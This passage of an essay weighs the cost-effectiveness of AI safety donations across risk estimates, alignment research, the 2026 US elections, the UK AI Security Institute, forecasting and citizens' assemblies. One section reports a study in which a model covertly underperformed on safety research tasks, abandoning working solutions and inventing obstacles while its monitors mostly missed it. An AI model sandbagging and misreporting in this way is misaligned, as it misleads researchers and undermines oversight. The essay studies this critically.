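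In the article, Hazem also put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.75% and credited the figure to Samotsvety, a forecasting group. A member of the group pointed out that its actual estimate, from 2022, was 25%. Hazem added a correction in May 2026 and now endorses the article only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. If doubling the field's cumulative effort costs another $3.5 billion and cuts the risk by 5%, a 0.75% risk falls by 0.0375 percentage points, at a cost of about $930 million per 0.01 points. With a 25% risk, the reduction is 1.25 points and the cost is $28 million per 0.01 points, so the error raises the estimated cost 33-fold.

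The newest figure comes from a website, described in *Introducing Impact List*, that ranks philanthropists by the good their donations do. Its default estimate in mid-2026 was $1.2 million for each one-in-a-million cut in AI risk, or $120 million for 0.01 percentage points. Language models produced most of the site's estimates, drawing heavily on earlier work by effective altruists. The site doesn't yet distinguish the effect of the next dollar from the average effect, so its figure may be too optimistic for a field whose funding has just tripled.

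The lowest cost estimate concerns a single politician, Alex Bores, who wrote a New York AI safety bill called the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* argued that $85,000 to $105,000 would raise his chance of winning by one percentage point, and that a win would lower existential risk by 0.02 percentage points. At that rate, lowering existential risk by 0.01 percentage points would cost $4 million to $5 million. *Epistemic spot check* rebuilt the election half of the model and got a much wider range for the cost of one percentage point in the chance of winning, with the middle half of estimates running from $36,000 to $380,000. It also noted that the model estimates the cost of changing who wins. Estimating the effect on AI risk would also require estimating which laws one more representative could get passed and how much those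 laws would help.

| Estimate | What the money buys | Cost of 0.01 points | Weakest input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greaves and MacAskill | $1 billion of targeted AI work in 2021 | $10 billion at most | $1 billion averts 1% of catastrophes |
| *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* | One more career, at an invented $5 million | $10 million to $32 million | 100,000 workers would remove 20 points |
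| Hazem's model, with the field's recorded funding | A doubling of all work so far | $28 million or $930 million | 5% less risk per doubling |
| *Introducing Impact List* | An average AI safety donation | $120 million | Estimates made mostly by language models |
| *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* | A better chance for one candidate | $4 million to $5 million | A win removes 0.02 points |

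The highest figure is more than 2,000 times the lowest. The range is even wider in AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation*, which puts the yearly cost of lowering extinction risk from any cause by 0.01 percentage points at between $1.1 billion and $3.5 trillion. Jones also had to guess how much spending reduces risk. The model behind the recommendation to spend at least 1% of GDP assumes that spending a year's entire GDP would eliminate half of the risk that money can eliminate. In the scenarios where the best policy is to spend nothing, the risk is generally low and spending does little to reduce it.

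Another figure that circulates, $100 million for 0.01 percentage points, is what one person was willing to pay, not a measured cost. It comes from *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021), whose author was happy to fund work at that price, leaned against it at $1 billion and opposed it well above $10 billion. One reply reached a similar range, $34 million to $340 million, by assuming how good existing grants were and working backwards, which its writer called the wrong method. In 2022 the original author added that the true cost was more likely to be higher than lower, and worried that others would build on such fragile numbers. Estimates like these may agree only because the people making them have read each other's work.

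Very low cost estimates deserve particular suspicion. A commenter on the microdooms post cited Karnofsky's 2011 argument that donors shouldn't take rough estimates literally, even when they are unbiased. Suppose a donor expects 0.01 points to cost about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten, and then reads an equally uncertain estimate of $5 million. The donor should average the two on a logarithmic scale, which gives a new best guess of $50 million. If the estimate is less certain than the donor's original guess, the best guess should move less.

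General reformers could use the same unit. At Impact List's price, a $10 million hiring campaign would have to lower AI risk by about 0.0008 points to match AI-specific work. At Greaves and MacAskill's price, 0.00001 points would be enough. Nobody could detect either change, but the early steps towards it are sometimes visible. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* suggests estimating a project's chance of success at each step towards its goal, but warns that people who take this method far enough may stop trusting their own results.

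### Does alignment research change how models behave?

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested several ways of training older Claude models to behave well. They trained one model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, then tested it on fictional dilemmas in which the model itself could misbehave. Its misbehaviour fell to about zero, even though advising someone on a dilemma is a very different task from facing one. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

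Training directly on cases like those in the test worked less well. It raised the models' test scores but did not improve their behaviour in separate audits, so a funder who saw only the test scores would have paid for the less effective method.

This is good evidence that alignment research can change models, and that the change sometimes carries over to situations the training didn't cover, so it counts against the view that alignment is hopeless. It doesn't show how much the research lowers the risk of catastrophe, because the models were older and the dilemmas were fictional. A much more capable model might recognise a test, or face an incentive to misbehave that researchers hadn't thought to include.

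Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because a few methods can generalize well while most don't. Lindsey's remark is a reason to expect less from another dollar spent on the usual kind of training. But it also means that much of the problem remains unsolved, and finding out why some methods generalize could improve all later training.

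We can't infer much from either result about what a donor would add, because Anthropic would probably do much of this work anyway to improve its product. Outside audits may be a better use of charitable money. A company that trains its models on something close to its own tests can report excellent scores and sincerely believe them, and only someone with different tests will notice the problem.

### Can the field use the money?

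Someone has to find good projects before donors can fund them. If each grantmaker can direct about $30 million a year, as Coefficient Giving's recruiters estimated for a new hire, directing the $1.85 billion expected in 2026 would take about 62 grantmakers. A field with $10 billion a year would need more than 300. Grantmakers could also make larger grants, but they would then have to accept more spending that they now consider too weak.

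Sums of that size are possible. The AI news site Transformer reported in March 2026 that Anthropic employees planned to give away billions, and that people disagreed about whether this would be good for the organisations receiving it. Much of this wealth is in technology shares, which fell after the November elections on fears that the winners would slow data centre construction, according to *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026). Stricter AI policy could therefore leave AI safety donors with less to give.

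Many people want to join the field. Hazem cites figures from MATS, a large training programme for AI safety researchers, that show applications growing 1.8-fold a year while the number of working researchers grows 1.25-fold. After three years at those rates, there would be three times as many applicants per working researcher as there are now. More money for training would leave more people waiting for jobs unless somebody also started organisations and found people to supervise the new staff.

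New staff take time to become useful as well. At Norwegian universities, the less productive half of researchers produce 15% of the output, or 0.3 times the average per person. Hazem assumes that beginners work at this rate for two years and at 0.7 times the average for the next two. Someone who starts 3.6 years before the decisive period for AI then does 2 × 0.3 + 1.6 × 0.7, or about 1.7 years of an average researcher's work. Someone who starts two years before that period does 0.6 years of such work. Hazem also assumes that only 30% of this work is additional, because another applicant would often have taken the job and done it equally well, which reduces the 1.7 years to about six months. The 30% is a guess, but the long queue of applicants suggests that it shouldn't be close to 100%.

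A laboratory can add computing power more easily than staff. It can rent more within days, and many alignment experiments need large models. But people still have to choose the experiments and understand the results. Suppose a laboratory's output is proportional to the square root of its staff times the square root of its computing power. Doubling both would double the output, while doubling only the computing power would raise it by 41%. Donors could therefore spend a great deal on computing power and still get some benefit, though less per dollar than if they could also find the staff.

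AI systems might remove the shortage of people by taking over much of the research. They are already speeding up AI development. Irwin and colleagues describe a report in which METR estimated that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic had doubled in a year, in large part because AI was doing some of the work. If AI sped up safety research by the same amount, safety researchers would keep up with the systems they study but have fewer months to do their work.

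Safety research may not get the same speed-up from AI as research to make AI more capable. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse on some safety research without saying so. OpenAI staff had seen the model abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks that differed only in their stated purpose. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the purpose was safety research and about 16% when it was making AI more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

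At those rates, a safety team would need 1.6 times as many attempts to complete the same number of items. The hidden failures could do more damage than the need for extra attempts. If a model drops a promising method and reports that it doesn't work, researchers may abandon an idea they should have pursued. OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed this behaviour. Donors who pay for AI labour should therefore expect to pay people to check negative results as well as positive ones.

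The gap might not last. It grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, and OpenAI hasn't found the exact cause. It was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI accepts that for many such tasks the model would arguably have been right to refuse openly. A developer that got models to refuse openly would at least know which work to give to people. For now, anyone forecasting that AI will do most safety research can't assume that a given amount of AI labour will achieve as much in that field as in others.

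### What the 2026 elections showed

Some AI-specific money goes into politics, and the November 2026 US elections were its first test in a general election. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that super PACs focused on AI had spent $72.3 million by 6 November. (Super PACs are groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.) Groups on the industry's side spent $27.9 million, and groups wanting tighter control of AI spent $44.4 million. The second figure combines groups worried about catastrophe with populist groups, which Gage counts as a separate faction.

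"Industry" and "safety" are loose labels here, because AI companies and their leaders funded both sides. Leading the Future, the main group on the industry's side, got $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* reported that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, part of the main campaign operation for AI safety.

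The groups seeking tighter control could cite very good election results. All 11 candidates whom the two populist groups tried to defeat lost. Voters also voted against the industry on 40 of 41 local ballot measures about data centres. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their decision.

The candidates' defeats are weaker evidence of the groups' influence than they look, because Democrats won far more seats than almost anyone had predicted. If each of the 11 had a 95% chance of losing without the groups' involvement, the chance that all of them would lose was 0.95¹¹, or 57%. With an 80% chance each, it was 9%. Both figures assume the races were independent, but a national landslide moves many races in the same direction, so the true figures would be higher.

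Several analysts doubt that AI decided many of the races. Hashim (2026) writes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI doesn't seem to have determined how people voted, outside certain local contests and ballot measures. Irwin and colleagues think it probably mattered indirectly, through worries about the economy, corruption and a government that serves the rich. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills blamed on data centres. When both candidates in a race promise to act on AI, a voter worried about it has less reason to prefer one.

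The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. The exit poll fits that view, but voters who called something a major factor might have voted the same way without it. Public anxiety also doesn't show that the super PACs' spending worked, since people can dislike data centres without seeing an advertisement.

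Donations are also less likely to change who wins in a landslide election, because fewer races are close. If the $44.4 million had reduced AI risk by as much per dollar as donations to Bores are claimed to, it would have removed about 0.1 percentage points of risk. Most of the money probably did far less, since many of the races it funded may not have been close.

The spending could still help regulation, because members of Congress who saw the industry's groups do badly may be less afraid to vote for it. WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas, and Hashim thinks strong AI legislation is now much more likely. But most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and on election night the Democrats seemed headed for as many as 56 seats. A new law would also need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override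 his veto.

The industry may also have plenty left to spend. The three $25 million gifts to Leading the Future total $75 million, nearly three times what the industry's super PACs had reported spending on races. Some of the difference may have gone to costs that the reported spending leaves out. If the rest is unspent, safety donors could face much more opposition over a particular bill in 2027 than they did in these elections.

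### Could the extra work do harm?

Muehlhauser warns that AI governance projects often do harm as easily as good, and temporary bans on data centres are an example. Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs told investors after the elections that such bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. A delay might give researchers time to make AI safer. It might also send the data centres to countries that supervise AI less, or make computing too expensive for university safety laboratories while the richest companies carry on. Someone trying to prevent a catastrophe could therefore either support or oppose the bans.

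Technical research can do harm too. In a comment on Hazem's article, Michael Dickens argued that much past safety research did harm because it made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. Dickens also thinks work on today's models may draw people away from the harder problem of controlling much more capable ones. In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that even worthless research does harm, because it takes up attention and because researchers who exaggerate their progress encourage false hope.

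Even a small risk of harm can noticeably raise the cost of achieving a given expected benefit. If good and bad outcomes are the same size and a project has a chance *h* of doing harm, its expected value is (1 − 2*h*) times what it would be if it were sure to help.

| Chance that the work does harm | Share of its value left | Cost of 0.01 points, starting from $120 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100% | $120 million |
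| 10% | 80% | $150 million |
| 30% | 40% | $300 million |
| 50% | 0% | No amount is enough |

The 30% row describes a serious possibility. According to a commenter on Hazem's article, the default settings in a cost-effectiveness model from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, give a small AI alignment project a 96.4% chance of having no effect, and a 70% chance that any effect it does have is good. These settings are guesses that users can change, but they come from people trying to help donors choose such projects, not from opponents of the field.

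The usual reply is that donors can pay for research into which projects help. Suppose ten policy projects are each equally likely to do one unit of good or one unit of harm. Funding all ten achieves nothing on average. If a study correctly identifies each project as good or bad 80% of the time, about five will pass, four good and one bad, and funding only those produces a net gain of three units. That gain comes entirely from the study, so in a field as uncertain as Muehlhauser describes, the research could be worth more than any of the projects.

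The study is less useful when most projects are known to be good. If nine out of ten help, funding all ten gains eight units, while funding only those that pass gains about seven, because the study wrongly rejects nearly two good ones. The study would still be worth using if money were scarce, since the projects that pass are better on average.

This kind of research works best when people disagree about something observable. Researchers can check whether companies moved abroad after an earlier rule, or whether a new alignment method mostly made the product more capable. Dickens recommends that anyone starting a career in the field first work out why past safety research did harm and how to avoid repeating that harm. A bill to slow down AI is harder to judge in advance because its effect depends partly on what foreign developers do with the extra time, which they may not have decided yet.

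## Which institutional work is both neglected and useful for AI?

Karnofsky proposes an alternative to broad reform, which is to first identify the measures that would most reduce the largest risks, then look for institutional changes that would help governments judge and adopt them. This is why he became interested in safety standards for AI companies and in "nearcasting", which means working out what people should do if very powerful AI arrives in a world much like today's.

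A ban on releasing any AI model that could help someone build a biological weapon requires someone to decide how much help is too much, skilled testers to examine each model before its release, and an official with the power to block it. If a country has the testers but no such official, creating that power is an institutional change worth paying for as a donor. A general reform of the civil service might eventually lead to the same power, but much less directly.

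*Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. For example, the country has no agreed thresholds for acceptable risk, no legal power to obtain models for testing, no duty on developers to report incidents and no power to halt a release. Each gap is a much narrower problem than "bad government", and one law could close several of them.

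Planning backwards still requires people to pick the right measures. A ban on release doesn't help if the danger arises while a company is using a model internally, a gap the MPs list separately. Changes that support several measures are safer choices. For instance, a legal right to examine models would help with testing before release, checks on internal use and investigations after an accident.

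### Government experts who can test AI

Britain's AI Security Institute opened in November 2023, and its budget of £66 million a year pays for more than 100 technical staff. They test models, tell developers about flaws and brief ministers. According to the institute, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser, so its findings can reach the Prime Minister directly.

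The best evidence that the institute changes decisions comes from its work with companies. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute's testers found more than a dozen weaknesses that would have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. OpenAI's own testers might have found some of these later, but even if they would have missed only three, the institute's testing was useful because an attacker may need only one.

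Its effect on ministers is harder to isolate. On 29 November 2026 the institute wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though the institute was highly uncertain about this. It also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The next day Burnham published the letter and announced a Cabinet committee on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) also describes a plan for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which Britain hopes to agree with other countries during its G20 presidency in 2027.

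But Burnham had already promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript in which the Prime Minister credits the institute, the AI companies and other national leaders. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee that listed the ten gaps, adds that its report had set out many of the same principles two weeks earlier. The letter probably influenced the timing and urgency of the announcement more than the decision to act on AI, and a Cabinet committee doesn't reduce any risk until it makes decisions.

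The institute can only test what companies choose to show it. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports in September that both companies might keep new models from the institute, and Anthropic had already declined to submit one within the previous month. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes the institute as highly effective but points out that it depends on the companies' goodwill. Burnham's announcement asked companies to cooperate but did not require it.

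Access alone wouldn't be enough. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, concluded in July that the testers have world-class technical ability but are disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The institute wants a regulator that can demand models for testing, set conditions for their release and step in when someone identifies a harm.

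Giving the institute legal powers may now be more useful than hiring more testers. As a rough calculation, suppose the institute has a 70% chance of seeing an important model before release, and a law would raise this to 95%. The institute would then test about 36% more of the important models. If its tests are currently worth the £66 million a year they cost, the law would add roughly £24 million a year in value, and drafting it would cost far less than that. The gain would be smaller if companies responded by releasing models late in Britain, or not at all. Firms in the United States and China develop most of the advanced models, and Britain has little legal power over them.

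The testing also carries some risk. Eastern Eye, a British newspaper, reports that the institute halted some programmes after incidents in its own tests, none of which caused real-world harm. The institute accepted that it shouldn't have allowed unrestricted internet access without closer supervision, and it suspended further tests of Anthropic's Mythos model. Parliament has had trouble supervising the institute. In a letter of 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026), as Byrne's committee was then called, complained that a request for a meeting had still not been confirmed after almost two months.

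Government expertise is more neglected in some countries than in others. In Britain, HM Treasury has promised the institute another £120 million, and legal authority is scarcer than money. The American centre that does similar work has less than a fifth of what one think tank says it needs, so more staff could help a good deal there. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help, and a small grant might do more in one of those than in London.

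Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up the institute, told CEPA that it succeeded because of early political support, freedom to operate, funding and talented staff. The government gave it unusual freedom without first reforming the civil service. This was quick, and it worked well enough that technical experts accepted lower salaries than companies offer. But it is easier to make exceptions for one small institute than for every department that will eventually need people who understand AI.

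### Forecasts that bear on a decision

Greaves and Tarsney think forecasters could help estimate when very advanced AI systems will arrive, what kind of organisation will build them first and how quickly their abilities will grow afterwards. They suggest training more professional forecasters, directing their efforts better and putting the results to use.

Their judgement that this work is "quite neglected" dates from 2023, and current spending is hard to estimate because intelligence agencies, betting sites and charities all fund parts of the field. Known grants are small. For instance, the $275,000 for Manifold Markets is about 0.015% of what donors expect to commit to AI-specific work in 2026. AI tools make it even harder to decide which spending to count, because companies spend enormous sums on improving their models' reasoning, and any forecasting project can use the results.

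Companies have less reason to pay for adapting AI models to public decisions. A model could read every submission to a government consultation and pick out proposals that both sides would accept. It could also draft forecasts on hundreds of questions for people to check, which would make weekly updates practical. These tools could help people reason together, but an interest group could use similar tools to flood the same consultation with thousands of plausible submissions.

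Forecasters have shown that they can be accurate at low cost, but officials have rarely used their forecasts. Karnofsky's method suggests fixing this by choosing the decision first and then asking for the forecast. Burnham, for example, hopes for a G20 agreement on AI in 2027 but accepts that the world can't wait for the leaders' summit that November. A government in this position has to decide whether to introduce its own interim rule.

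Suppose the rule would cost £10 billion and would fully prevent £40 billion of harm if AI systems start to improve themselves without human involvement before the summit. The rule is worth having if the chance of this is above 25%. Ministers think it is 20%, so they wait, with an expected loss of £8 billion. Now suppose a careful forecasting exercise is equally likely to move their estimate to 35% or to 5%.

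| Result of the exercise | What ministers do | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 35% | Bring in the rule | £10 billion |
| 5% | Wait | £2 billion |
| Average of the two | | £6 billion |

The exercise is worth £2 billion on average, because half the time it leads ministers to do something different.

These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a few forecasts on the right questions could be worth more than a large programme on interesting ones. If ministers acted on only one such forecast in twenty, the exercise would still be worth £100 million. Practical use therefore seems the scarcest of the three improvements that Greaves and Tarsney propose. A donor might pay for a forecaster to work in the team preparing a decision, so that someone notices if the estimate crosses the threshold.

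The best AI models come from the companies that governments want to regulate. Officials who use a company's model to assess that company's safety claims can't easily tell whether the model's mistakes favour the company. They can compare models from rival companies, but rivals may share an interest in lighter regulation.

### Letting the public decide how much risk is acceptable

Testers can estimate how likely a model is to help an attacker, but they can't decide how much risk society should accept in return for better medicines or cheaper goods. The British MPs put the lack of risk thresholds first on their list of gaps, and argued that a government accountable to Parliament must ultimately make such decisions. Democratic procedures designed for AI could help it decide. In a citizens' assembly, for example, randomly selected residents hear from experts, discuss a question over several sessions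 and recommend an answer.

The AI & Democracy Foundation works on procedures like these. It advises governments and AI companies, supports people who build tools for public deliberation, and passes on money from other funders. It divides its work into strategy, capacity-building, and adoption. Capacity-building means increasing the supply of workable democratic systems, and adoption means persuading institutions to use them.

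This could lower AI risk in two ways. Companies may find it harder to dismiss a threshold chosen by ordinary people after careful discussion as the work of officials who don't understand the technology. The threshold may also last longer, because a new government would have to overrule a recommendation from the public as well as its opponents' policy. But an assembly might choose a weaker threshold than AI safety donors would like, and a donor who wants to fund a fair procedure has to accept that.

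Assemblies have the advantage of speed. If the decisive period has an even chance of arriving within five years, an assembly that takes nine months keeps about 90% of its value for AI, while a ten-year reform keeps 25%. An assembly also doesn't require anyone to win a ballot measure.

There is much less evidence of results for the foundation than for the British institute. Its home page describes its aims and services but doesn't give a budget or name a decision that the foundation has changed, so a donor would need to ask for both. The donor could also check whether anyone has agreed to respond to an assembly's recommendations. Without that agreement, another excellent assembly adds to the supply of recommendations but may have no effect. A pilot is more promising when a minister or company promises in advance to adopt the recommendation or explain publicly why not.

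Suppose an assembly costs $1 million and its recommendation has a 2% chance of changing an important rule. If a written promise from the regulator would raise that chance to 10%, the promise is worth as much as four more assemblies, which would cost $4 million, assuming the chances add up. An organisation with good political contacts could therefore be a better choice than one with better methods of deliberation.

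### Improving how other people's money is spent

In a crowded field, an adviser can do a lot of good by improving how other people spend their money. The commenter who defended Power for Democracies in reply to Alene pointed to Giving Green's $56 million for climate projects, and thought most of it came from people who mainly care about the climate. If so, little of it came out of other causes that effective altruists support. The commenter also said that one animal welfare fund raised twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, so effective altruists' interest in democracy and climate hadn't obviously reduced its funding.

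The adviser's achievement is the difference between what the donors funded and what they would have funded without the advice. Nobody can directly observe what they would have funded, and the table shows how much the size of the achievement depends on it.

| Where the $56 million would otherwise have gone | Gain, measured in donations to the recommended groups |
| --- | --- |
| Nowhere, because the donors would have kept it | $56 million |
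| Groups half as good | $28 million |
| Groups 90% as good | $5.6 million |
| The same groups | $0 |
| Something twice as good | −$56 million |

If the adviser had spent $10 million to direct this money, the third row would be a loss. Asking donors what they had planned to do gives some evidence, but they may flatter the adviser or misremember. A better check would be to compare donors who received the advice with similar donors who hadn't received it yet.

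The total is also weak evidence of how much another dollar for the adviser would move. Advisers usually reach the most persuadable donors first, so an organisation that has moved $50 for every dollar of its budget might move only $5 with the next one. To estimate that, a donor would want to know how much more money the adviser moved the last time its budget grew.

Donors concerned about AI face a further loss. Suppose an adviser with a $1 million budget achieves as much as $5 million of ordinary democracy donations. If a dollar of democracy work reduces AI risk only 2% as much as a dollar of AI-specific work, the adviser reduces AI risk as much as $100,000 of AI-specific donations would. The adviser is then poor value for a donor who counts only AI, even though a donor who cares about democracy would get excellent value.

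The argument also applies to AI-specific money, now that there is so much of it. Making the $1.85 billion expected in 2026 achieve 1% more would be worth $18.5 million. When the field had $6.6 million a year, the same improvement was worth $66,000, hardly enough to pay one salary. The argument applies to government budgets too. The Prime Minister's Office says the latest Budget put another £500 million into testing advanced AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Advice that made this spending 1% more useful would be worth £5 million if officials followed it and wouldn't have thought of it themselves.

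### Is this still institutional reform?

The British institute is AI-specific work if classified by its purpose, and its budget is already part of the AI-specific total. Citing it as proof that institutional reform is neglected and effective credits general reform with a success that belongs to AI-specific work.

A useful test is whether the work would still be worth funding if AI stopped advancing tomorrow. Faster hiring for government specialists would still be worth funding, but once the institute's staff had finished with the existing models, most of its testing would not. A general forecasting programme would carry on predicting wars and epidemics, though questions about self-improving AI would lose most of their interest. The AI & Democracy Foundation does both general and AI-specific work. An assembly on AI risk thresholds is AI-specific, but a well-tested way of running assemblies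 could also help with housing or pensions.

By this test, much of what Karnofsky's method recommends is AI-specific, because the method starts from AI. Donors who like institutional work can use it to find projects within the AI field, but it doesn't show that they should fund general reform. The projects it identifies also have to compete with alignment research and other AI-specific work for the same money.

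Some general reforms are neglected and also help with AI. In November 2026 a cyberattack forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. The government plans to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that tightens the rules for hospitals and for energy and water companies, and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Britain would need these rules even if attackers didn't use AI. An amendment would commit ministers only to reviewing whether the rules should also cover the government's own services. A small group could fill a gap by working out how to extend them, even though the field already has hundreds of millions of pounds. Better cyber defences mainly reduce misuse, but they would also make it harder for an AI system that had escaped human control to take over a computer network.

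The best reform for democracy is unlikely to also be the best for AI, though reformers sometimes claim that it is. If someone ranked 100 reforms by their effect on each, and the two rankings were unrelated, the chance that the same reform came top of both would be 1%. The rankings are probably related, because a government that can't carry out its decisions does badly at everything, but the ten gaps on the MPs' list suggest that the connection is weak. For example, a legal right to inspect AI models would do a lot for AI safety but very little for the quality of elections.

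Reformers don't need such a strong claim. A reform can rank second on each count and still do the most good overall, like the niche that both of a foundation's teams turned down.

Either way, the benefit to democracy and the benefit to AI safety need separate evidence. Whistleblower protection, the last gap on the MPs' list, might do a lot for both, because a general law would cover staff in hospitals and banks as well as AI companies. To support the claim about democracy, reformers could check whether similar laws elsewhere led to more reports of wrongdoing and whether anyone acted on them. For AI safety, they would need to find out whether employees at AI companies know about dangers that outsiders don't, and whether fear of being sued or dismissed keeps them quiet. A law that exposed a lot of hospital fraud could still do nothing for AI safety if the main obstacle at AI companies were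 a confidentiality agreement that the law didn't override.
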